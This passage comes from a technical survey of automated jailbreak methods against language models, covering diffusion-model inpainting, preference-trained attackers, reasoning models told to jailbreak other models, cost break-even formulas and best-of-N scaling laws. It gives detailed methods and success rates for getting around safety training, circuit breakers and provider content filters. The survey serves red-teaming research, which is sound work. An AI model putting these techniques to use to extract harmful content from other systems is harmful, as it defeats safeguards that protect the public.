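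VERA trains a new attacker for each request to approximate a distribution of this kind. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* instead uses a diffusion language model, which can already sample from it. Such a model learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides of them, so it learns prompts and answers jointly. It generates text by filling in blanks over a series of steps. Normally the user supplies the prompt and the model fills in the answer, but the attack, called Inpainting, fixes the answer and has the model fill in the prompt.

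The fixed answer is an affirmative opening line, which the benchmark JailbreakBench supplies for each of its 100 harmful requests. The model then writes a 64-token prompt in 64 steps, without access to the target or the original request. Because the opening line restates the request, the prompt stays roughly on subject, but it may ask for something slightly different. In one published example, a request for a blackmail message became a request for a notice about blackmail.

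### What determines the chance of success

The per-sample success chance α is the probability that the diffusion model writes a prompt from the set that works on the target. The paper explains why α might be large by comparing both models with a common reference distribution p_ref, which one can think of as the text that most language models learn from. It makes two assumptions, using the total variation distance from the discussion of SALSA:

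- **Generator fidelity:** the generator's distribution over prompts, given y*, is within ε₁ of the reference's.
- **Target fidelity:** the target's distribution over answers, given any prompt, is within ε₂ of the reference's.

A judge scores answers from 0 to 1, and a prompt works if its expected score is at least τ. The argument has three steps. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a prompt's expected score on the target differs by at most ε₂ from its expected score under the reference. Any prompt that scores at least τ + ε₂ under the reference must therefore work on the target. The generator's probability of writing a prompt from that group is within ε₁ of the reference's, so

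α ≥ p_ref(prompts scoring at least τ + ε₂ | y*) − ε₁

For example, let τ = 0.5, ε₂ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.05. If 8% of the reference's prompts score at least 0.6, then α is at least 3%, and 100 samples have at least a 95% chance of including a success. The bound does not depend on the attacker's choice of target, so the same prompts should work on every target close enough to the reference. This is one of several explanations for why attacks transfer.

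Safety training is a problem for this argument because it is meant to move the target away from the reference on harmful prompts. If the reference would usually answer a prompt and the target nearly always refuses, the distance between their answers is close to 1. Once ε₂ exceeds 0.5 in the example above, the required score is greater than 1, which no prompt can reach, so the bound gives no information.

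The paper replies that the reference can be any distribution close to both models on the prompts that matter, not just the pretraining data. If the reference is the safety-trained target itself, ε₂ is zero, and success depends on whether the generator writes the prompts that still work after safety training. The paper accepts that safety training shrinks this set, and offers its experiments as evidence that the generator can still find the remaining prompts.

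This reply is consistent, but it removes most of the theory's explanatory power. With the target as the reference, explaining why α should be large requires explaining why the generator should match the target's remaining weaknesses, and shared training data no longer explains that. The experiments can show that α is large enough for an attack without showing that the fidelity assumptions are the reason.

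Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, question whether a diffusion model can reliably predict which prompts come before a harmful answer, since developers usually filter harmful material out of pretraining data. They also point out that low perplexity does not prove that a prompt would get past a modern safety filter, and the original experiments did not test this.

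### Results on robust models

The main experiments used LLaDA-MoE, an open diffusion model without instruction tuning, and sampled 2,000 prompts from it for each request. An attack counted as a success if any answer scored above 0.5 under StrongREJECT. The table gives the ASR on three versions of Llama 3 8B. Developers had trained one to resist disturbances to its internal activity (latent adversarial training), one with circuit breakers, and one on a mixture of such disturbances and attack prompts (MixAT).

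| Attack | Attempts per request | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | One search of up to 500 rounds | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PAIR | 20 | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| Random character changes | 2,000 | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting | 2,000 | 98% | 100% | 88% |

PAIR is an older method in which a prompted language model proposes a jailbreak and revises it after seeing the target's answer. Its budget was a hundredth of Inpainting's. An attack with α = 0.0015 would succeed on 95% of requests in 2,000 attempts but on only 3% in 20. The comparisons with GCG and PAIR are therefore weak evidence of which method writes better prompts.

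The last three rows are more informative because they have equal budgets. Paraphrasing is a particularly useful control because it also produces thousands of readable versions of a request. Inpainting's lead over paraphrasing suggests that conditioning on the answer helps, beyond the benefit of rewording the request many times.

Judging errors also accumulate over 2,000 attempts. When the researchers rescored the answers with the HarmBench classifier, Inpainting's ASR fell from 98% to 82% on the first model, from 100% to 91% on the second, and from 88% to 45% on the third. Inpainting still beat random character changes, which scored 3%, 85% and 1%, but the MixAT result depends on the judge.

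The researchers also sent 100 prompts per request to ChatGPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, with its thinking budget set to the minimum. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, random character changes on 13%, and GCG prompts developed on Llama 3 8B on 4%. Comparing inpainting with random character changes is fairer than the earlier comparison with GCG, because both methods had the same budget and neither used ChatGPT-5 to develop its prompts. The test does not show how well inpainting would work when the model has more time to reason.

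Using the target to guide the sampling did not help. In one experiment, the program generated several candidates at each step and kept the one that made the target most likely to give the wanted answer. Drawing more unguided prompts worked at least as well for the same number of queries to the target.

### What the generator needs to have learned

If the theory is right, a diffusion model that has learned more about ordinary text should be a better attacker. The paper compares three models.

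| Diffusion model | Training tokens | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Models trained on more data produced better attacks in every column, but nearly all of the improvement came between Dream and LLaDA. Dream also began as a left-to-right model and only later learned diffusion, which the researchers think made it worse at working back from answers to prompts. The LLaDA model trained on almost nine times as much data as the other did only 2 to 8 percentage points better, although two of the three targets left little room for improvement. Three models with different designs are weak evidence for a general effect of data.

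Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, largely removed the ability to attack. This fits the explanation, because such training rewards predicting answers from prompts and does nothing to maintain the ability to infer a prompt from its answer. The paper suggests that developers could release only instruction-tuned diffusion models, but the untuned weights of the models in the table are already public. Another defence, adversarial training on prompts sampled this way, substantially reduces Inpainting's success.

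### Training the same model to attack

The cleanest test of what training adds is to train the diffusion model itself. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, did this with a method they call Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). It repeats three steps for six cycles:

1. The diffusion model writes prompts for 60 JailbreakBench requests, the target answers them, and StrongREJECT scores the answers.
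2. For each request, the program pairs some of the highest-scoring prompts q⁺ with some of the lowest-scoring prompts q⁻.
3. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer q⁺ to q⁻.

DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ(β [log(π_θ(q⁺)/π_0(q⁺)) − log(π_θ(q⁻)/π_0(q⁻))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and π_0 is the original model. The loss falls when training makes q⁺ more likely relative to q⁻ than it was originally. The method needs only the target's text answers.

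Limbach and colleagues gave each attacker 512 attempts per request and required a StrongREJECT score above 0.8, because lower thresholds produced more false positives. The table shows ASR on 40 requests that IHO had not trained on.

| Target | PAIR | Inpainting, untrained | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65% | 53% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 68% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
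| Latent adversarial training | 12% | 23% | 38% | 45% |
| Circuit breakers | 12% | 25% | 17% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers with a safety filter | 0% | 20% | 10% | 57% |

By this measure, training the diffusion model raised its ASR by 22 to 47 points. Models trained to attack in other ways did not always beat an untrained one. Jailbreak-R1, the reinforcement-learning attacker, did worse than untrained Inpainting against circuit breakers, and AmpleGCG failed on every request against the last four targets.

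The measured benefit of training depends heavily on how strict the judge's threshold is. At a threshold of 0.5, the untrained model already scored 95% to 100% on the first three targets, so training could add little. Against circuit breakers, it scored 85% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.8, while IHO scored 100% and 72%. Training therefore made little difference to whether the attacker could get some harmful content from an ordinary model, but a large difference to whether it got an answer the judge rated seriously harmful.

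Some of this improvement may be specific to StrongREJECT, which supplied the training signal. Under the HarmBench classifier, IHO's advantage over untrained Inpainting shrank from 47 points to 10 against circuit breakers, although it stayed at 20 points against latent adversarial training. Limbach and colleagues also had a team member label answers without knowing which attack had produced them. Untrained Inpainting's success rate against circuit breakers was 36.7% under StrongREJECT but only 11.7% under the human labels. IHO still did better after the researchers corrected for such errors.

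The low-scoring prompts in the training pairs were often empty or gibberish, and Limbach and colleagues suggest that the first training cycle taught the model to write coherently as well as to draw harmful answers. They also found a bug in the original Inpainting code, which its developers have since fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed record that the first version of the Inpainting paper reported success rates of 91% against latent adversarial training and 93% against circuit breakers. The revised version reports 98% and 100%, and the fix may account for some of the increase.

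The difference was largest on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider also runs a content filter. With 128 attempts per request, untrained Inpainting succeeded on 27.5% of requests and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%. IHO reached 85% when trained on GLM and 92.5% when trained on Qwen2.5-32B. Limbach and colleagues first planned to attack OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for such work.

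### Continuations from an ordinary model

Models other than diffusion models can also write attacks without being trained to. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 continues the harmful request with about 30 more tokens, as it would continue any text. LIAR samples many continuations, tries each on the target model, and keeps the best.

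Beetham and colleagues compared LIAR with AdvPrompter, which trained for 22 hours before writing its first attack. LIAR produced 100 attacks in 45 seconds. The researchers tested the attacks on open models from 2023 and judged success by checking the responses for refusal phrases.

| Target | AdvPrompter, ASR@1 / @10 / @100 | LIAR, ASR@1 / @10 / @100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 26.9% / 84.6% / 99.0% | 12.6% / 53.1% / 97.1% |
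| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% / 67.5% / – | 0.9% / 31.4% / 79.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% / 96.1% / – | 34.3% / 73.9% / 96.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% / 7.7% / – | 0.7% / 2.3% / 3.9% |

Against Vicuna-7B, training the attacker roughly doubled the success rate of a single attempt, but the difference almost disappeared after 100 attempts. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 attempts from the untrained model had half the success rate of ten from AdvPrompter, and AdvPrompter with a warm start reached 46% in ten attempts. Repeated sampling can replace training only if the untrained model has a reasonable chance of writing an attack that works.

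The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect sampling to catch up. If π_0 is the untrained model and π* is the best possible attacker, it bounds LIAR's shortfall in reward after N samples by

KL(π* ‖ π_0) / (N − 1)

This formula cannot be an upper bound on the shortfall in success rate. If only one continuation works and GPT-2 writes it once in a billion attempts, the KL divergence is log(10⁹), or about 20.7. For N = 100, the formula then gives a shortfall of at most 0.21. But 100 samples would almost certainly miss that continuation, so the real shortfall would be almost 1.

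The keyword judge probably overstates LIAR's success too, because a continuation can change the subject. GPT-2 further trained on medical papers scored 19.7% on the first attempt against Vicuna-7B, compared with 12.6% for ordinary GPT-2. Medical papers seem unlikely to teach a model to jailbreak, so changes of subject may explain part of these scores.

Variety mattered here too. Making GPT-2 choose its most probable words almost every time raised ASR@1 to 18.6% but lowered ASR@100 to 84.6%. A moderate setting gave an ASR@1 of 15.6% and an ASR@100 of 99.0%.

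### Reasoning models told to attack

A more capable model than GPT-2 can follow an instruction to jailbreak another model, plan an approach and adjust to the target's answers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target using prompted attacks such as PAIR. They fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing but did not train them on attacks. Attackers that scored higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning succeeded more often, so some of the skill comes with general capability.

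In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four models that reason at length before replying as attackers. They gave each one a system prompt with instructions to obtain harmful information from another model and suggestions for persuading it. Each attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests, with no further human help.

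The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, but this is not the chance that a given attack works. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one answer from at least one of the 36 pairs of models received the highest harm score. Each request had up to 360 chances to succeed. The results for individual attackers and targets say more:

- **By attacker:** DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring answer for 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%.
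- **By target:** DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer for 90% of requests, GPT-4o for 61%, o4-mini for 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 3%.

Even these figures are the best results over several opponents and ten turns. But the targets rarely gave harmful answers when the researchers sent them the requests directly, so the conversations clearly made harmful answers more likely.

To test whether reasoning was responsible, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. Only four of 900 answers received the top score, and they concluded that reasoning is essential. The average harm scores only partly support this conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.89, well below DeepSeek-R1's 1.85 but above the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model that often revealed its strategy to the target or confused its role with the target's. Reasoning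 may help an attacker that stays on task, but reasoning models do not always stay on task.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not compare their attackers with trained ones, so their results cannot show whether a strong reasoning model needs attack training. Studies that tested the same small model before and after training found large gains. For example, Slingshot's success rate rose from 1.7% with only a prompt to 67% after reinforcement learning.

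Limbach and colleagues also applied their preference training to PAIR, with Llama 3 8B as the attacker. The attack's success rate rose on every target except the one with circuit breakers. On that target it fell, even though the average harm score on unseen requests rose from 0.014 to 0.046. They suggest the attacker had learned to ask for milder content, which the target supplied more often but which rarely scored above 0.8.

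## What a trained attacker costs and how its success scales

An attacker who trains a model pays most of the cost before writing a single attack. Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of each attack that the trained model writes, and C the cost of each separate search. For n attacks, the trained model costs T + nc in total, and separate searches cost nC. The two totals are equal at

n = T / (C − c)

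so training pays off for an attacker who needs more attacks than this.

### When training pays off

Paulus and colleagues report that AdvPrompter trained for an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes against targets with 7 billion parameters, then wrote each attack in one or two seconds. GCG and AutoDAN took 20.6 to 22.9 minutes to search for each attack. Including training, AdvPrompter's total running time therefore matched theirs after 42 to 47 attacks. It trained on two A100 GPUs, so if each search used one GPU, its total GPU time matched theirs after 85 to 94 attacks.

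Training AdvPrompter runs the target about as many times as 68 GCG searches, which falls between the figures above. AdvPrompter's training search makes up to about 5,600 trials per request, for 312 requests in each of ten passes, or about 17.5 million trials in total. GCG's standard settings use 256,000 trials per request.

AmpleGCG has to attack many more requests before it saves compute overall. Liao and Sun report that it wrote 200 suffixes for each of 100 requests in 6 minutes on one A100, while separate GCG searches on the same requests took 122 hours. But its training data came from GCG searches on 445 requests, which would have taken about 540 hours at the same rate. AmpleGCG therefore can't save compute overall until it has attacked at least 445 requests.

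Excluding training time, the speed-up is C/c, which is about 800 for AdvPrompter and 1,200 for AmpleGCG. Including the training time T, the speed-up after n attacks is nC / (T + nc), which approaches C/c only when n is very large. For AdvPrompter, the table uses 20.6 minutes per search (C) and 1.5 seconds per attack (c). For AmpleGCG, each batch of 200 suffixes counts as one attack.

| Requests attacked | Speed-up, AdvPrompter | Speed-up, AmpleGCG |
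|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 169 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 593 | 190 |

A value below 1 means that separate searches would have been faster. In an experiment with 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, AdvPrompter would be about 11 times as fast as separate searches and AmpleGCG only about 1.2 times as fast. Someone who obtains an attacker that another group trained spends only c, and so saves time from the first attack.

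A universal suffix can also be reused across many requests, which makes it a stronger competitor to a trained attacker than a separate search for each request. Finding one took 5.6 to 6 hours in Paulus and colleagues' tests, and reusing it requires no further search. AdvPrompter took almost three times as long to train, so the extra time is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often. On Vicuna-7B, it beat AutoDAN's universal suffix only when each method had ten attempts, and ten separate searches for universal suffixes would have taken 56 to 60 hours.

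Liao and Sun found their 257 universal suffixes in a single 6-hour search, while AmpleGCG required 540 hours of searching. AmpleGCG succeeded on five more requests out of 100 than those suffixes did on AdvBench, and on 19 more out of 100 on the unfamiliar requests of MaliciousInstruct.

### What the speed-ups leave out

The break-even formula treats one generated attack as equal to one search, although a search may succeed more often. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Separate GCG searches, which succeeded 23.7% of the time in Paulus and colleagues' tests, would succeed on about 237 of them and take 343 hours. AdvPrompter without a warm start, given ten attempts per request, would succeed on about 77 and take 20 hours, including training. AdvPrompter takes less time per success, but it succeeds on about 160 fewer requests, so it may not help an attacker who needs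 an answer to a particular one.

Published costs also tend to cover only the run that worked. The 16 hours, for example, exclude Paulus and colleagues' failed attempt to train an attacker with reinforcement learning. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that the success rate of an attack's best variant doesn't show whether most variants work or whether finding one that works took a long search.

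For a closed target, the number of queries may matter more than GPU time. RL-Hammer made 99,200 attempts during training, and a provider can charge for queries, limit them or suspend the account, as OpenAI did with Limbach and colleagues.

Filtering AmpleGCG's training data also requires judging answers. GCG tried about 192,000 candidate suffixes per request on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the filtering may have meant generating and grading roughly 85 million answers. Liao and Sun list the same 122 hours for GCG whether they tested only its final suffix or every candidate, which suggests that the figure excludes the time spent generating and grading answers.

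Using a cheap judge does not always lower an attack's success rate. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge that scored prompts during the attack. The success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge did raise the success rate of the prompt it ranked highest, because it chose more accurately among the same prompts. This result probably does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the judge's scores also change what the attacker writes.

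A new version of the target may require retraining the attacker. Someone who retrains AdvPrompter for each version must run about 45 attacks on that version before the time saved makes up for the training time. A company testing its own models on thousands of requests will easily reach that number, but someone with a few questions won't.

### More attempts at the same request

If each attempt at a request has a chance α of success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − α)^k, which falls exponentially with k. This chance, averaged over many requests, can fall much more slowly. Suppose half of the requests have α = 0.1 and the other half have α = 0.001. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average α of 0.0505.

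| Attempts | Easy half, share unbroken | Hard half, share unbroken | All requests | If all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 18% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

After 100 attempts, nearly all the unbroken requests are hard ones, and the average falls only as fast as they do. With more levels of difficulty, each level takes over as the easier ones run out. If α is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly

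∫₀¹ (1 − α)^k dα = 1 / (k + 1)

This is close to a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by the same number, here ten.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version. If the density of α near zero is proportional to α^(b − 1), then for large k

−log(ASR@k) ∝ k^(−b)

The left side is close to the failure rate when ASR is near 1. The power law arises because the requests still unbroken after k attempts are mostly those with α below about 1/k, and the share of such requests is proportional to k^(−b). They also proved the converse under mild assumptions, so a lasting power law requires a particular supply of very hard requests.

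The data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which used an attack that requires no training. A program randomly changed a request, for example by scrambling or capitalizing some letters, until the target gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. It got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of 159 HarmBench requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, with more attempts, the attack improved exponentially on individual requests, but its average across requests followed a power law for most models. Against Llama 3 8B, the average improved faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the available attempts, so the data lacked the very hard requests needed to produce a power law.

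The two Claude figures imply an exponent b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts would reduce −log(ASR) by a little less than half. Extending the line gives an ASR of 88% at 100,000 attempts and 99% only at about a billion. This is too long an extrapolation for a defender to rely on, but it shows how many more attempts the last few requests would take if the law holds.

The forecasts worked fairly well over shorter ranges. Hughes and colleagues predicted the text results at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

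Fitting the distribution of α can take fewer attempts than fitting a line to the success rates. The main difficulty is that a request with α = 0.0001 will usually show no successes in 100 attempts, so it looks the same as one that can't be broken. Schaeffer and colleagues' method counts the requests with no successes and fits a distribution that puts the same share of requests in the lowest range of α. On simulated data, its relative error in b was about a tenth of the line-fitting method's. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the results of a few attempts per request and uses it to predict the ASR for many attempts.

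### Whether the power law lasts

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. It proposes that the logarithm of α follows a bell curve across requests, with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. As a result, b slowly rises with the number of attempts, and the attacker does better in the long run than a fixed power law predicts. This distribution fitted five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and predictions based on up to 100 variations of each prompt stayed accurate up to 10,000 variations.

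The fitted values show why the spread of difficulty matters as much as its average.

| Target | α of a typical request | α of a request two standard deviations harder | Attempts for a 95% chance on the harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.8% | 1.2% | about 250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2% | 0.04% | about 8,300 |

A typical request is four times harder on Qwen than on Gemma, but the hard request is more than 30 times harder. These figures can't be used to rank the models by safety, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each model.

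Some researchers have reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of benchmarks. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once the number of attempts is far above 1/α for that request, the average must fall exponentially, as in the last row of the two-group example.

Judging errors can also make success appear to rise with more attempts. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged requests many times, a refusal-keyword judge reported success on 100% of them, a grading model on 50%, and an informal manual review on 42%. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand, which makes their success rates more reliable. But their program had already stopped trying requests that the judge wrongly marked as successes, so the curves for some models flattened too early.

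All these formulas require attempts that differ from one another. At 500 attempts on GPT-4o, randomly changing the request succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate from repeating it unchanged. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for variety by dividing the number of different answers to each request by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means few attempts repeated an earlier one.

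The same mathematics applies to independent samples from a fixed trained attacker, but training changes the distribution of α. AdvPrompter's success on Vicuna-7B levelled off after about ten attempts, which suggests that α was fairly high on most requests and close to zero on the rest. Training can therefore raise the success rate at small k while leaving a group of requests on which more sampling will rarely succeed.

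### More capable attackers and targets

Panfilov and colleagues measured how success depends on the general ability of prompted attackers and their targets. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For each of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, they recorded the highest ASR among four attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts.

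They defined the capability gap δ using the logit function, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a straight line between δ and the logit of ASR for each target. The median line was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

The strongest attackers scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. For an attacker at that level, the line gives the following predictions.

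| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

An attacker therefore loses most of its success once the target is clearly more capable. Panfilov and colleagues use the same line to forecast that human red-teamers, whom they place at 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, will become less effective against future models. The forecast depends heavily on small differences near the top of the benchmark. Against a target at 90%, the line gives humans a success rate of about 31%, as it does for any attacker and target of equal capability, but against a target at 95% it gives 11%.

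The trend does not prove that greater ability makes a target safer, because newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety training, and the study could not measure the two separately. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. They suggest that unusually strict safety training was responsible. If so, developers can make a model much more resistant to attack without making it more capable.

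Attack training can probably do the same for an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may miss a weak model that has learned to attack, but add that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones. Training against a 32-billion-parameter agent raised the ASR@10 of Slingshot, a 7-billion-parameter attacker, from 15% to 80%. On the median line, an untrained attacker's MMLU-Pro score would have to rise from 40% to 80% for a similar improvement. The comparison is rough because Slingshot had to make an agent take actions, while the curve describes attempts to elicit harmful answers.

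*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, with attackers based on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each attacker had 120 attempts per request, and the HarmBench classifier and a refusal check judged the answers. The last column gives results with ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests with hand-written rules and puts them into fixed templates.

| Target | Simple prompt | Jailbreak-R1 (trained) | ReNeLLM (not trained) |
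|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 65% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 76% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27% | 59% | 56% |

Training raised success by 16 to 32 percentage points without making the attacker larger, so a curve based on prompted attackers can seriously underestimate trained ones. It can also underestimate untrained attackers with better instructions, since ReNeLLM beat Jailbreak-R1 on three of the four targets. The capability gap helps predict how well a given prompted attack will work, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what a small model can do.

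### What is lost by not searching afresh

A trained attacker answers every request with the same parameters, so its attack on a particular request is usually worse than the best one that a search could find. The difference is called the amortization gap. For a request x, it is

L(x, q_θ(x), y) − min over q of L(x, q, y)

where L is the loss, q_θ(x) is the trained model's suffix and y is the wanted response. The gap is never negative. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a separate search gives an estimate.

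Paulus and colleagues' results can be used to compare success rates. AutoDAN is the fairer baseline because GCG can write gibberish. All the figures are for a single attempt, scored by a keyword judge.

| Target | AutoDAN, separate searches | AdvPrompter, training requests | AdvPrompter, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 56.7% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 80.3% | 48.7% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.2% | 69.6% | 54.3% |
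| Falcon-7B | 100% | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.9% | 8.0% | 1.0% |

On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter lost 36 points on requests it had trained on, because one set of parameters did not fit all of them equally well. It lost another 23 points on new requests. More training on the same data might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second probably requires more varied training requests.

Repeated sampling recovers much of the difference. With ten attempts at each of its training requests, AdvPrompter broke Vicuna-7B on 93.3% of them, slightly more than a single AutoDAN search did. Writing ten attempts takes 10 to 20 seconds, compared with more than 20 minutes for the search. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten attempts raised the success rate only to 17.6%.

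An attacker can also use the trained model to guide a search, as Paulus and colleagues did when they used AdvPrompter to propose candidates for AutoDAN. In their test on 20 requests, this made the search about ten times faster because it needed one or two rounds per token instead of about four, typically tried 48 candidates instead of 512, and computed no gradients.

This hybrid makes up for its training time almost as soon as AdvPrompter does alone. If each guided search takes a tenth of AutoDAN's 22.9 minutes, the hybrid takes less total time than AutoDAN after about 47 attacks (972 / (22.9 − 2.3)), compared with 42 for AdvPrompter without a search. Cutting the time per attack tenfold already saves 90% of it, so any further speedup can save at most the remaining 10%. However, the search needs access to the target's output probabilities during every attack.

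### Learning during the attack

Red-TTT instead closes the gap by continuing to train the attacker during its attack on each request. The method needs only the target's text answers. It divides 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight and updates a small set of added weights, called an adapter, after each round. It discards the adapter before the next request.

Most attempts fail at first, so Hu and colleagues use a reward that distinguishes degrees of failure. It combines the HarmBench classifier's confidence, a StrongREJECT score and a small bonus for longer answers that are not refusals. They reduce the StrongREJECT part if a check for words shared with the original request indicates that the attacker has changed the subject.

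The attacker needs only one success per request, so its average prompt matters less than its best. Red-TTT therefore replaces GRPO's advantage with

A_i = exp(β r_i) / Σ exp(β r_j) − 1/n

where r_i is the reward of prompt i, n is the number of prompts in the update, and β rises from 0.33 in the first round to 5 in the last. For four prompts, the advantages work out as follows.

| Reward | GRPO | Red-TTT, first round | Red-TTT, last round |
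|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.28 | +0.09 | +0.67 |
| 1.5 | +0.67 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| 0.2 | −0.91 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −1.04 | −0.07 | −0.25 |

Early updates make both good prompts more likely, as GRPO does. By the last round, the update makes only the best prompt more likely and makes even the second-best less likely. Concentrating on one kind of prompt would be mode collapse in an attacker meant for many requests, but it does less harm when the attacker will be reset after the current request. The program also keeps the best prompts from earlier rounds and includes two of them in each update.

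Across 12 combinations of attacker and target, Red-TTT raised the average attack success rate (ASR) to 72.4%, from 55.9% for the same attackers left frozen and also given 120 attempts. Jailbreak-R1 had already been trained offline, yet Red-TTT still raised its ASR by 12.5 to 23 points. On Llama 3 8B with a simple attack prompt, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. Hu and colleagues measured that ratio only for this combination and do not claim it holds elsewhere.

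The HarmBench classifier both guided the training and judged the results. Hu and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash rescore the simple-prompt attacks. Averaged over the four targets, the results were:

| Judge | Frozen attacker | Red-TTT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 38% | 57% | 19 points |
| Gemini, same instructions | 25% | 35% | 9 points |
| Gemini, stricter instructions | 18% | 26% | 8 points |

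Under stricter judging, Red-TTT still succeeded on about 40% more requests than the frozen attacker, but its gain in percentage points fell by more than half. Hu and colleagues conclude that the effect does not shrink, which is roughly true only of the ratio. On gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5% when Gemini judged with the same instructions, so most of the original successes on that model are doubtful.

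The method also depends on its particular combination of settings. On Llama 3 8B, the full version scored 66% and the frozen attacker 49%. The full version's score fell to 50% with GRPO's advantage in place of the new one, to 46% without the stored prompts, and to 46% with 40 prompts in each of three rounds.

Some of the improvement came from overcoming the attacker's own safety training. In two published examples, the untrained Qwen model at first refused to write an attack. Panfilov and colleagues removed such refusals before their experiments, and doing the same here might have narrowed the gap between the frozen attacker and Red-TTT. Refusals probably don't explain the gains for Jailbreak-R1, which had already learned to write attacks.

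Counting only attempts also understates the compute needed. Red-TTT gets its StrongREJECT scores by having the target grade its own answers, which adds about one call per attempt, or about 240 per request. The attacker also has to update its weights 15 times. It then discards what it learned, so it repeats all this work for every request, as a per-prompt search does. Hu and colleagues suggest carrying the adapter from one request to the next, which would spread the training compute over many requests, but they did not test this.

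## Transfer to closed models

Because training against a closed model takes so many queries, an attacker may prefer to develop the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers. Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things:

- **Prompt reuse:** someone saves prompts that worked on one model and sends them unchanged to another.
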